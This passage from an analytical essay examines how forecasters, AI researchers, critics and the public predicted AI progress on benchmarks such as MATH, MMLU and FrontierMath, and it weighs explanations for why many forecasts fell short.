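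The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term predictions deserve more trust, but so far it hasn't. Participants who did well on the 38 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk of human extinction than those who did badly. More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.

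## What did AI researchers, critics and the public expect?

AI researchers did not clearly do better than the tournament forecasters. Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted dates for AI milestones that were too late about as often as too early. In mid-2022 a new group answered the same questions and expected to wait years for several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months. Several well-known critics also underestimated progress, though some of their claims held up. There is very little evidence about what the public expected.

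*Language models surprised us* (Ajeya, 2023) recounts that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that the leap made by systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. He had evidently expected less, but his remark doesn't show how much less. Expressions of surprise differ in this way from checkable predictions, which name something that AI will or won't do, and a date.

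### The makers of MATH

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that accuracy on MATH was rising very slowly with model size. They argued that if the trend continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms, not just larger models. The claim held up fairly well, since Minerva's jump in accuracy in 2022 came mostly from new training text and majority voting rather than a larger model. But they did not say how soon such improvements would come.

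Steinhardt expected less progress than the forecasters he was paying. He wrote that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached as high as 50%. According to Ajeya Cotra, he also believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, but hardly any other researchers had written down a forecast.

Matthew Barnett, replying to Ajeya's essay, argued that MATH had looked harder than it was. He read through the problems and concluded that many, perhaps most, only required putting numbers into a standard method. The students in the original study had a time limit, so their scores may reflect time pressure as much as difficulty.

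### Three surveys of AI researchers

The best record of what researchers expected comes from three surveys with nearly identical questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which was sent in 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences; 352 replied. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports the second, which ran from June to August 2022 and received 738 responses. The third, in October 2023, drew 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals.

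Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Others gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

Forecasts often differ depending on whether people are asked for a year or a probability, though the two should agree. In 2016 the typical respondent asked for a year saw a 50% chance of an AI-written top-forty song within ten years. The typical respondent asked for a probability gave it only a 27.5% chance, according to Levermore (2023). Many people probably had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot.

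Four of the tasks are close to what reasoning benchmarks measure.

| Task | 2016 median, both ways of asking | 2016 median, asked for a year | 2022 median, asked for a year | When AI arguably succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2022 or 2023 |
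| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023, debatable since |

The essay forecast became famous because it seemed exactly right. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander was amazed that researchers in 2016 had named 2023, the year in which he judged that AI succeeded. But that date comes only from the half of respondents who were asked for a year. Grace and colleagues combined them with the other half and reported 2026, which is about three years too late.

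Judges also disagree about when AI met the survey's goal of writing an essay that would earn high marks and get past plagiarism detectors. On 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Levermore ruled that no system had yet done this. That summer, Ajeya Cotra wrote that GPT-4 did well even in college classes.

Alexander's three judges accepted ChatGPT as able to answer the open-ended questions, and Levermore also counted the task as done by February 2023. A strict reader could object that the survey described a system that finds its answers on the internet, which ChatGPT could not do when it came out.

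The clearest large error was the 2016 median forecast for the Putnam. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. This evidence is imperfect because the problems had been public for almost a year and the model used far more computation than a single attempt needs. But even if the true date for this milestone is a year or two later, the 2016 median was more than 20 years too late, while the 2022 median was close.

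The theorem task is harder to judge because the system must routinely choose the theorems itself. High scores on FrontierMath don't show that a system can do this, since people wrote those problems and already knew the answers.

### How good were the surveys overall?

Levermore scored all 32 tasks in the 2016 survey and found the researchers fairly accurate. By his count, they had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by early 2023, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have got by guessing 50% on every task. They would have done worse if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later.

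That score is less impressive than it sounds. Ten of the 32 tasks were achieved, so someone who had given every task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody knew that share in advance, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so they also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

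The researchers' errors roughly cancelled out in the average, because language and programming moved faster than they expected while games and robotics moved more slowly. According to Alexander's table, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. They also expected AI to beat the best players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, by 2020, but it still had not done so when Alexander wrote in 2023.

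The 2022 survey looks much worse. Alexander found that AI had already reached nine of the 32 milestones, each earlier than its median forecast in that survey. But the earliest median was 2024, so any milestone reached by 2023 was bound to count as early. The researchers' probabilities are more informative. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. Even if they had given all 32 nearly a 10% chance, they should have expected AI to reach only about three by then.

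Some of the nine had happened before the survey began. The poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so thought the question meant something harder.

Trick questions can't explain the whole error. Alexander looked at five tasks that ChatGPT accomplished about four months after the survey closed, and the median forecasts for these ranged from four to ten years. The error looks even larger under the survey's definition, which counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could choose to accomplish it within a year. OpenAI was only months from releasing ChatGPT, so the right answer for all five tasks was zero years.

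Alexander suspects that researchers picked waiting times that sounded reasonable, such as five years for a task of medium difficulty, whatever the date. If an event comes seven years after the first survey and one year after the second, someone who answers "in six years" both times will be off by one year in the first survey and five in the second. Across the 32 tasks, the median forecast moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, which is halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same waiting time.

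Mathematics was an exception. The Putnam forecast moved 24 years earlier and the theorem forecast 29 years earlier. Researchers had also brought forward their forecasts for AI writing long before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a separate survey, conducted mostly in late 2019, in which researchers expected an AI-written bestseller by 2034. Those surveyed in 2016 had expected one by 2059.

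ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought some forecasts forward modestly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that forecasts for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey still had later dates than researchers gave then.

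The 2023 respondents expected to wait 22 years for AI that routinely proves publishable theorems, and 27 years for AI that solves a famous open problem. The first figure implies 2045, later than the 2037 in the table, but this doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic. The 2023 figure combines both ways of asking the question, and people asked for probabilities usually give later dates.

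### Critics of language models

Critics made fewer predictions with specific dates than their reputations suggest, but they gave examples that anyone could test. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described one on Lex Fridman's podcast. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

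OpenAI's chatbots were answering LeCun's question correctly within about a year. By then people had discussed the example widely online, so the models could have memorized the answer to his exact question. But they also handled versions with other objects, which is harder to explain by memorization. The claim that no text-trained model would ever learn such facts was wrong.

LeCun still holds that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Models later struggled with questions about car washes and slotted spoons, which gives his view some support. However, those models could usually state the relevant fact, even though they failed to apply it.

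Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He suggested that the gains from larger models might already be running out, and that the measures that improved with size did not capture real comprehension. He also argued that neural networks would remain unreliable and prone to making things up unless they were combined with symbol manipulation, the explicit rule-based approach of older AI.

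Marcus's suggestion about diminishing gains soon looked wrong, with Minerva appearing less than four months later and GPT-4 within about a year. His warning about unreliability was much more accurate, as the results with irrelevant details and reworded puzzles show. The evidence for hybrid systems is mixed. AlphaProof paired a neural network with a formal proof checker, and many systems now write and run code, which Marcus counts in his favour. But DeepSeek-R1 and the Olympiad systems of 2025 reasoned in ordinary text.

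Marcus has since replied that he never denied deep learning would progress, and that the "wall" in his essay's title referred to reliability and reasoning. The essay partly supports this, but a reader who relied on its title in 2022 would have expected far too little progress.

In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter, who had earlier warned that programs could use tricks to pass the Winograd test, published GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions in The Economist. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that the model had no idea how clueless it was. A programmer soon showed that GPT-3 would reject many such questions when the prompt said that some made no sense. Hofstadter's examples showed a weakness in the model's default behavior, but they did not show that it was unable to recognize nonsense.

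A year later Hofstadter had changed his mind about the pace of AI progress. In an interview that Ajeya quotes, he said he had once expected anything like a human mind to be hundreds of years away, and that the accelerating progress had "completely caught me off guard". Prominent sceptics have rarely said so plainly that they were wrong. Even so, that same summer he published a scathing critique of GPT-4's attempt to imitate his prose.

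### Bets and stated probabilities

In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his midterm exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Barnett, the critic of MATH's difficulty, that no AI would get A grades on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm that March. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. One exam could not decide the bet, but in about two months AI had nearly closed a gap that Caplan had bet would last six years.

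In a discussion that began in late 2021, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano estimated the probability that AI would be capable of winning Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% and Christiano gave 8%. Christiano had generally expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did. In July 2025, two systems earned gold-medal scores, an outcome Yudkowsky had considered at least twice as likely as Christiano had. That is weak evidence about whose general view is better, as Christiano had pointed out in advance.

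Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both thought AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but they gave it higher odds than the superforecasters, who put the chance at 2.3% in 2022. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem in at least one year up to 2025, and set a rule for deciding which problem was hardest. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but Christiano's rule picked problem 3, which the system failed to solve. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems that reached gold-level scores both missed it. His low estimate for the hardest problem therefore held up, although he had underestimated the chance of a gold medal.

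The mathematician Terence Tao saw some of FrontierMath's most difficult questions before its launch in November 2024 and said they would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". A month after the launch, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about a quarter of the benchmark. This was consistent with his prediction, because about a quarter of the questions were much easier than the ones he had seen. Stronger evidence against his prediction came by September 2026, less than two years after his remark, when GPT-6 Astra had solved almost all of Tier 4, a set of questions that Epoch AI later created to be even harder.

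### The plateau of 2024

In 2024 many observers believed that progress had stalled after GPT-4. Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in October 2023 that he expected GPT-5 to be little better than GPT-4. Gary Marcus wrote in April 2024 that the gains from larger models were shrinking. When ARC Prize launched its contest that June, it said that progress towards general AI had stalled and that the field needed new ideas.

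People who thought progress was slowing had evidence. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, and the first models to pass it were only slightly better. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed larger models, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up the first stage of training had levelled off.

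By November, though, the belief was out of date. OpenAI had announced o1 in September, and even models without reasoning training had been improving quickly since February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reports with a short post saying there was no wall.

People who had thought AI progress had plateaued reacted to o3 in different ways. ARC Prize called the December result a surprising and important jump, and said people would have to revise their intuitions about what AI could do. It had asked for new ideas and regarded o3 as one, but insisted o3 was not general AI. Marcus was much less impressed, stressing that OpenAI had trained the model on the test's public tasks and had shown little about how it performed elsewhere.

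Sutskever's claim held up best because it was the narrowest. He was talking about one stage of training, and he said that researchers were looking for the next thing to scale, which turned out to include reinforcement learning. Observers went wrong when they inferred from slower gains with one method that progress in general would be slow.

### What the public expected

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the public in 2021 or 2022 what AI would score on MATH or any similar test. The closest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's sample of educated members of the public, whose forecasts were far less accurate than those of the superforecasters and experts in its 2022 tournament. But that comparison covers many subjects, so it doesn't show whether the public expected too much or too little of AI.

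Surveys of what people think AI can already do are also rare. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center showed Americans six everyday uses of AI, such as product recommendations and customer-service chatbots, and 30% identified all six. Pew was testing whether people notice AI and did not ask how well they think it reasons.

One survey that asked for a date suggests that the public did not always expect slow progress. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, by Anthis and colleagues, reports that in 2023 one in five US adults believed some AI was already sentient, and that the median forecast for when sentient AI would arrive was five years. Reasoning benchmarks don't measure sentience, which means having feelings or experiences, and there is no agreed way to check the forecast.

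The same survey found that 63% of adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. People can support such a ban whether they think the technology is close or a century away, so polls about worry and enthusiasm are no substitute for forecasts. Headlines calling ChatGPT "breathtaking" are slightly better evidence because they suggest that journalists had expected less, but none of those journalists had recorded their expectations beforehand.

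## Why did so many predictions fall short?

The people who forecast MATH scores in 2021 underestimated how fast scores would rise and were too confident in their forecasts. Two explanations have good support: several improvements arrived together, and tests that require many correct steps hide early progress. Other explanations are mostly conjecture, and the popular idea that people can't grasp exponential growth fits the MATH forecasts poorly. A few famous misses may also have created a false impression that forecasters generally underestimate AI.

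### Starting from the current score

People who estimate an unfamiliar quantity often start from a number in front of them and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. For people forecasting MATH scores in August 2021, that number was the current score of 6.9%. A participant in Hypermind's contest, commenting on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, recalled that the site plotted current scores. The participant guessed that this lowered the forecasts of people who knew little about the subject.

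Measured in log-odds, forecasters expected only about a quarter of the improvement that occurred. They expected the score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, which would nearly double the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, from 0.074 to 0.145. In log-odds, that is a rise of 0.67, from −2.60 to −1.93. The actual score was 50.3%, which has log-odds of 0.01, a rise of 2.61.

| Date | MATH forecast made in 2021 | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds | Score divided by the previous one |
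|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 8.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| June 2024 | 31% | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| June 2025 | 52% | 21 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The forecast rise over the four years was 2.7 units in total, about as much as the score actually rose in the first ten months.

Anchoring could explain these numbers, but so could a considered belief that mathematics is hard for language models. Separating the two would require showing different starting numbers to different forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people that came close to doing this by accident. When it asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or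 3.4 times the starting figure, and the result was $30.4 billion. Applying the same multiple to the correct figure would have given a forecast of about $21.8 billion, closing only 40% of the gap between the median forecast and the result.

The same survey gave early respondents an outdated record of 55% for SWE-bench Verified, because the organisers took several weeks to add o3's score of 71.7%. Some people apparently based low forecasts on the old number. But the median forecast was 88%, well above the 80.9% that models reached.

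Anchoring on a starting number can lower forecasts, but it explains only part of these errors. It can't explain why Hypermind's forecasters overestimated progress on adversarial images.

The forecasters of 2021 could have used progress on other new benchmarks as a better guide than MATH's own score. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) examines a published chart of past benchmarks and notes that many showed a huge gain at first and slower gains afterwards. On another benchmark it discusses, the best score rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then took four more months to pass 90%. A forecaster who had started from this pattern would have given a much higher probability to a large first-year jump on MATH.

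### Ranges that were too narrow

Overconfidence made the misses look worse, but it can't explain their direction. If the forecasts had been centred correctly but their ranges were too narrow, surprisingly high and surprisingly low scores would have been about equally common. On MATH and MMLU, nearly all the large surprises were scores higher than forecast.

Hypermind's limit on the width of a distribution explains only part of the shortfall, since Samotsvety had no such limit and still gave low odds to a score above 50.3% even by 2026. The shape of the distributions may have been a more serious problem. The record on a test can't fall, and it often stays flat until someone makes a serious attempt, so a single bell curve is a poor description of where it might end up.

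Suppose a forecaster in 2021 had thought there was a 75% chance that nobody would seriously attempt MATH within the year, leaving the score below 15%. She spread the remaining 25% evenly over scores between 15% and 60%. Her median would still have been below 15%, close to Hypermind's. But she would have given a score of at least 50.3% a probability of about 5%, so the result would have been surprising but not extraordinary.

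In July 2022, Steinhardt estimated the chance of progress on the MATH benchmark from how often record-setting papers appeared. He counted six language-model papers since the start of 2019 that had set records on a broad range of tests, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers aimed at mathematics he guessed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. He put the chance of no significant progress on MATH from either source at about 12%. His final forecast for accuracy on MATH ranged from 55% at the 10th percentile to 90% at the 90th.

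Practice with calibration seems to help forecasters judge the chances of extreme results. For the MATH score in 2024, Steinhardt's median was 80.7% and that of the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was 80%. His 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, which means a score at his would have half as many wrong answers as a score at theirs. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a result above his 95th percentile at 7%, and above the experts' at 15%. Steinhardt thinks most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

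### How multi-step answers hide progress

Most problems in MATH take several steps, and the grader gives no partial credit. Suppose an answer needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Log-odds per step | Whole answers right | Log-odds of whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8 | 3% | −3.5 |
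| 90% | 2.2 | 35% | −0.6 |
| 97% | 3.5 | 74% | 1.0 |

A model that scores 3% looks incapable, although it already gets most of the steps right. The two improvements in accuracy per step are almost equal in log-odds, at 1.4 and 1.3, but the score on whole answers rises by 2.9 and then by 1.7. Steady improvement in accuracy per step can therefore produce a jump in scores followed by a slowdown, even on the log-odds scale. MATH scores followed that pattern, rising by 2.6 in log-odds in the first year and 0.8 in the second. The match is at most suggestive, because new training text and majority voting also contributed to the first jump.

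The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition and subtraction stayed near zero until the model had 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

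The Word in Context benchmark shows how a lack of progress can mislead experts. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance with three times as many parameters and no major change in design.

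Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers keep score. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), they start from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss ℓ falls smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−ℓ), so the chance of getting L tokens right in a row is roughly

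e^(−Lℓ).

Per-token accuracies of 70%, 90% and 97% correspond to losses of 0.36, 0.11 and 0.03, each about 3.4 times smaller than the one before. If the loss follows the power law that researchers usually find, increasing model size by the same factor twice would produce these two reductions, but the score on ten-token answers would rise from 3% to 35% and then to 74%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the sudden jump in performance became a smooth rise. When they kept the original marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules,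 both of which are all-or-nothing.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier and found it incomplete. They agreed that the loss often improves in small models whose scores are still flat. But that finding doesn't predict the model size at which the score will start to rise or explain why the intermediate steps become good enough. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists also think the 2023 paper did not fully rule out emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps but not all. In some cases, otherwise identical models trained from different random starting points split into two groups instead of varying around one average.

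The dispute matters less to forecasters than it seems to, because both sides agree that a published score can stay near the floor while the model improves in ways the score doesn't show. A smooth hidden trend helps forecasters only if someone measures it in advance and can convert it into a score, and the conversion is difficult even for single-step questions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% gets the question right if the other three options have 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrong if one of them has 40%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the model's probabilities for particular wrong options will change.

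Past improvement on a task is also a poor guide to its next improvement. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* compared three sizes of PaLM across many tasks. The gain from the small model to the medium one explained only about 4% of the variation in the gain from the medium model to the large one. Noise probably exaggerates this result. If the medium model scores too high on a task by chance, the first gain looks too large and the second too small, which can hide a real relationship. Averages over many tasks should be easier to predict because such errors partly cancel out.

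### Gains that arrived together

Minerva combined a large model, training on mathematical text, written reasoning steps and majority voting. Someone who considered these separately in 2021 might have judged each one modest or uncertain and overlooked their combined effect, which can still be large. For example, if five independent improvements each have an even chance of adding six points, the expected gain is 15 points and the chance of no gain is only about 3%.

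In a one-hour meeting, Steinhardt and his research group tried to add up the following year's gains. They listed possible improvements to Minerva and guessed how many points each would add to its MATH score. A year later, he estimated what had actually produced the gain.

| Source of improvement | Guess in July 2022 | Estimate a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among answers better than by majority vote | 8 points, perhaps 25 | None that counted |
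| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 4, if anyone tried it | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
| More training text to go with the larger model | Not on the list | 2 |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| Total | 14 easy to imagine, 21 at the median if a large company tried | 18 |

Steinhardt gives the total gain as 18 points, although the difference between 50.3% and 69.6% is 19.3.

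Steinhardt overlooked the extra training text and the possibility that a new model would be worse than the previous record-holder, Minerva, in some respects. The version of GPT-4 that set the new record had trained on 1.5 billion tokens of specially chosen mathematical text, while Minerva had trained on 26 billion. Steinhardt also expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, but most of them did.

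The most useful clue on his list was an existing measurement. When the medium-sized Minerva wrote 256 solutions to each problem, at least 68% of the problems had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning, but a majority vote scored only 43.4%. The model evidently produced right answers to many problems where the vote chose a wrong one, so a better way of choosing could raise the score without any new mathematical ability. His group also estimated that arithmetic errors accounted for about 15 of the 50 points that Minerva was missing, and considered those errors fairly easy to fix.

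Researchers could already have achieved part of the next gain on MMLU by combining existing systems, so the official record understated what they could do. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, while Chinchilla, which held the overall record, scored 54.9%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57, so using Minerva for them and Chinchilla for the rest would have raised the record by 6.7 points.

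Steinhardt's MATH forecast came out slightly too high instead of far too low. Listing the sources may have helped, but the result does not show that it did, because he got the same answer, 71%, with a cruder method. MATH scores had risen 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and he assumed that progress would continue at 60% of that pace. He then raised his median to 73%, partly because he had been too cautious before and partly because Metaculus users expected more. On MMLU, he assumed that progress would slow to 75% of its earlier pace, and his median of 82% was 4.4 points too low.

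### Could anyone have predicted o1?

Reasoning training can't explain the early misses, because MATH scores beat the forecasts in 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI didn't announce o1 until September 2024. Minerva's result alone had already raised expectations greatly. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected a MATH score of 52% in 2025, and in July 2022, Metaculus users expected 88%. Models reached 97.3%. The first forecast was too low by 3.5 units of log-odds and the second by 1.6, so more than half of the original error had disappeared two years before o1.

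Extrapolating from training computation would not have predicted o1's performance. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to the computation used to train them. On that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training computation to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to that computation. So a forecaster using this curve would have predicted a score close to GPT-4o's, even knowing exactly how much computation o1 would use.

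If we assume for illustration that training computation grows fourfold a year, a ninefold increase takes about 19 months, and in that sense o1 arrived about a year and a half early.

The estimate is very rough. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave values from 1 to 100, with a central figure of about 10. Reasoning models also write far more before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking on, and about half of its gain came from the extra tokens rather than the training.

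The performance of models before o1 gave little indication that writing out more reasoning would help. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, the original GPT-4 benefited little from more computation at the time of answering. Someone who tested it in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that longer reasoning was not worth pursuing.

Extrapolating over calendar time works better, because a trend over time includes the average effect of past inventions. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes this argument, warning that methods ignoring such advances will predict scores that are too low. It estimates a model's general ability from its release date, then its test score from that ability. But a trend that reflects the average invention still misses the effect of an unusually large one. On Epoch AI's index, the first reasoning models were about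 nine months ahead of the older trend, and the older trend's error grew because progress was faster afterwards.

After April 2024, the index rose by 15 points a year, up from 8. A forecaster who assumed then that the earlier rate would continue would have been about 12 points too low by December 2025. On the invented test used earlier to explain the index, with a slope of 0.2, a model that the forecaster expected to score 50% would have scored about 91%.

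A better-fitting curve is easy to find in hindsight. Epoch AI got its best fit by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, but nobody could have done that before reasoning models existed. It also notes that several changes, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, happened within the same few months, so the data can't be used to separate their effects.

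A forecaster would also have needed to know which tests would benefit from reasoning. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain. Writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken were among the tasks that improved little. In 2024, forecasters could reasonably have allowed for some new method, but they could not have predicted from the scores when it would arrive or how it would affect a particular test.

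### Exponential growth and bounded scores

A test score can't keep growing by a constant percentage. Four doublings would take a MATH score of 6.9% past 100%. Yet commentators often blame poor AI forecasts on people's tendency to underestimate this kind of growth, as they do with compound interest, because they imagine something closer to a straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead models scores with an S-shaped curve, which is flat while a test is too hard, roughly straight in the middle, and flat again once the test is too easy.

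The lower part of such a curve looks exponential, so the bias could matter there, but the 2021 forecasts don't show it. Each year's forecast was 1.5 to 1.8 times the previous one (see the last column of the first table). The forecasters predicted almost exponential growth of about 66% a year, so the shape of their curve was reasonable, but it rose far too slowly.

Revenue is a better test for the bias because it has no ceiling near its current level. But many respondents to the 2025 survey understood that revenue growth would compound and still picked too low a rate. They explicitly assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold.

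Expecting exponential progress leads people to overestimate gains near the top of a test. Some respondents argued that SWE-bench Verified had reached the steep part of its S-curve and that scores would soon be close to 100%, but progress stopped at 80.9%.

### Human difficulty and memorable failures

Some direct evidence suggests that forecasters underestimated progress partly because they assumed that tests that are hard for people would also be hard for machines. The 2025 survey asked about Cybench, a set of problems from professional cybersecurity contests, and the median forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents had written. Some had stressed how hard the problems were without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others had expected laboratories to hide good results because high scores on hacking tests would invite scrutiny. This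 evidence is limited because the sample was small and included only people who chose to explain their forecasts.

Less evidence supports the idea that memorable failures lowered forecasts. An AI model miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is easy to remember and share, and it could well lower someone's expectations of how AI will perform at mathematics. But nobody has shown that forecasters who had seen more such failures made lower predictions.

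Free chatbots can't have caused the misses in Hypermind's first contest, which closed in 2021, or the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended in October 2022, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. People may have later judged AI by old or free products, and the gap between products could be large. ChatGPT got a D on Bryan Caplan's midterm, while GPT-4 got an A. Testing whether this influenced public opinion would require asking people which model they had used as well as what they expected.

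### Is there a general bias?

Writers on AI forecasting often cite MATH because the miss was so large. Hypermind's contest as a whole looks less one-sided, with two results far above the forecasts, one somewhat above and one somewhat below. Picking examples after seeing the results makes forecasts look more biased than they were.

Larger sets of questions provide little evidence of a general bias. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Hypermind's contest began just afterwards, so a forecaster who had studied this record would have had some reason to be more cautious. A March 2023 analysis found that Metaculus forecasts were less accurate on some AI questions than on the site's questions in general. That suggests AI is hard to predict, but it doesn't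 show that the errors favour one direction.

Enthusiasts have overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. This accuracy shows that not all forecasters underestimate progress, but half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so it is weak evidence about forecasters with more ordinary views.

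The choice of tests may explain part of the pattern. Contest organisers tend to ask about tests that laboratories care about, and laboratories then work to raise their scores on them. Progress was slower than forecasters expected on adversarial images, and Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML's unusual programming tasks, which had not been a focus of training. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated how much concentrated effort can raise scores on a single test, rather than AI progress in general. SWE-bench Verified is evidence against this explanation, since laboratories competed openly on it and its score still fell short of the forecasts.

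There were also fewer separate surprises than missed forecasts. GPT-4 raised the records on both MATH and MMLU in 2023, and reasoning training contributed to both o3's FrontierMath result and the 2025 Olympiad medals. A forecaster who didn't foresee one of these advances could be wrong about many tests at once. Three or four unexpectedly large advances between 2022 and 2025 are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than a dozen independent misses would be.

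The timing of deadlines also made forecasts look better or worse by chance. Minerva's release on the closing day in 2022 hurt Hypermind's forecasters. The 2024 deadline helped them because it fell in June, less than three months before o1 scored 94.8%, so their forecast was compared only with the weaker results from before reasoning training. This kind of luck can't explain the miss of at least 45 points for June 2025.

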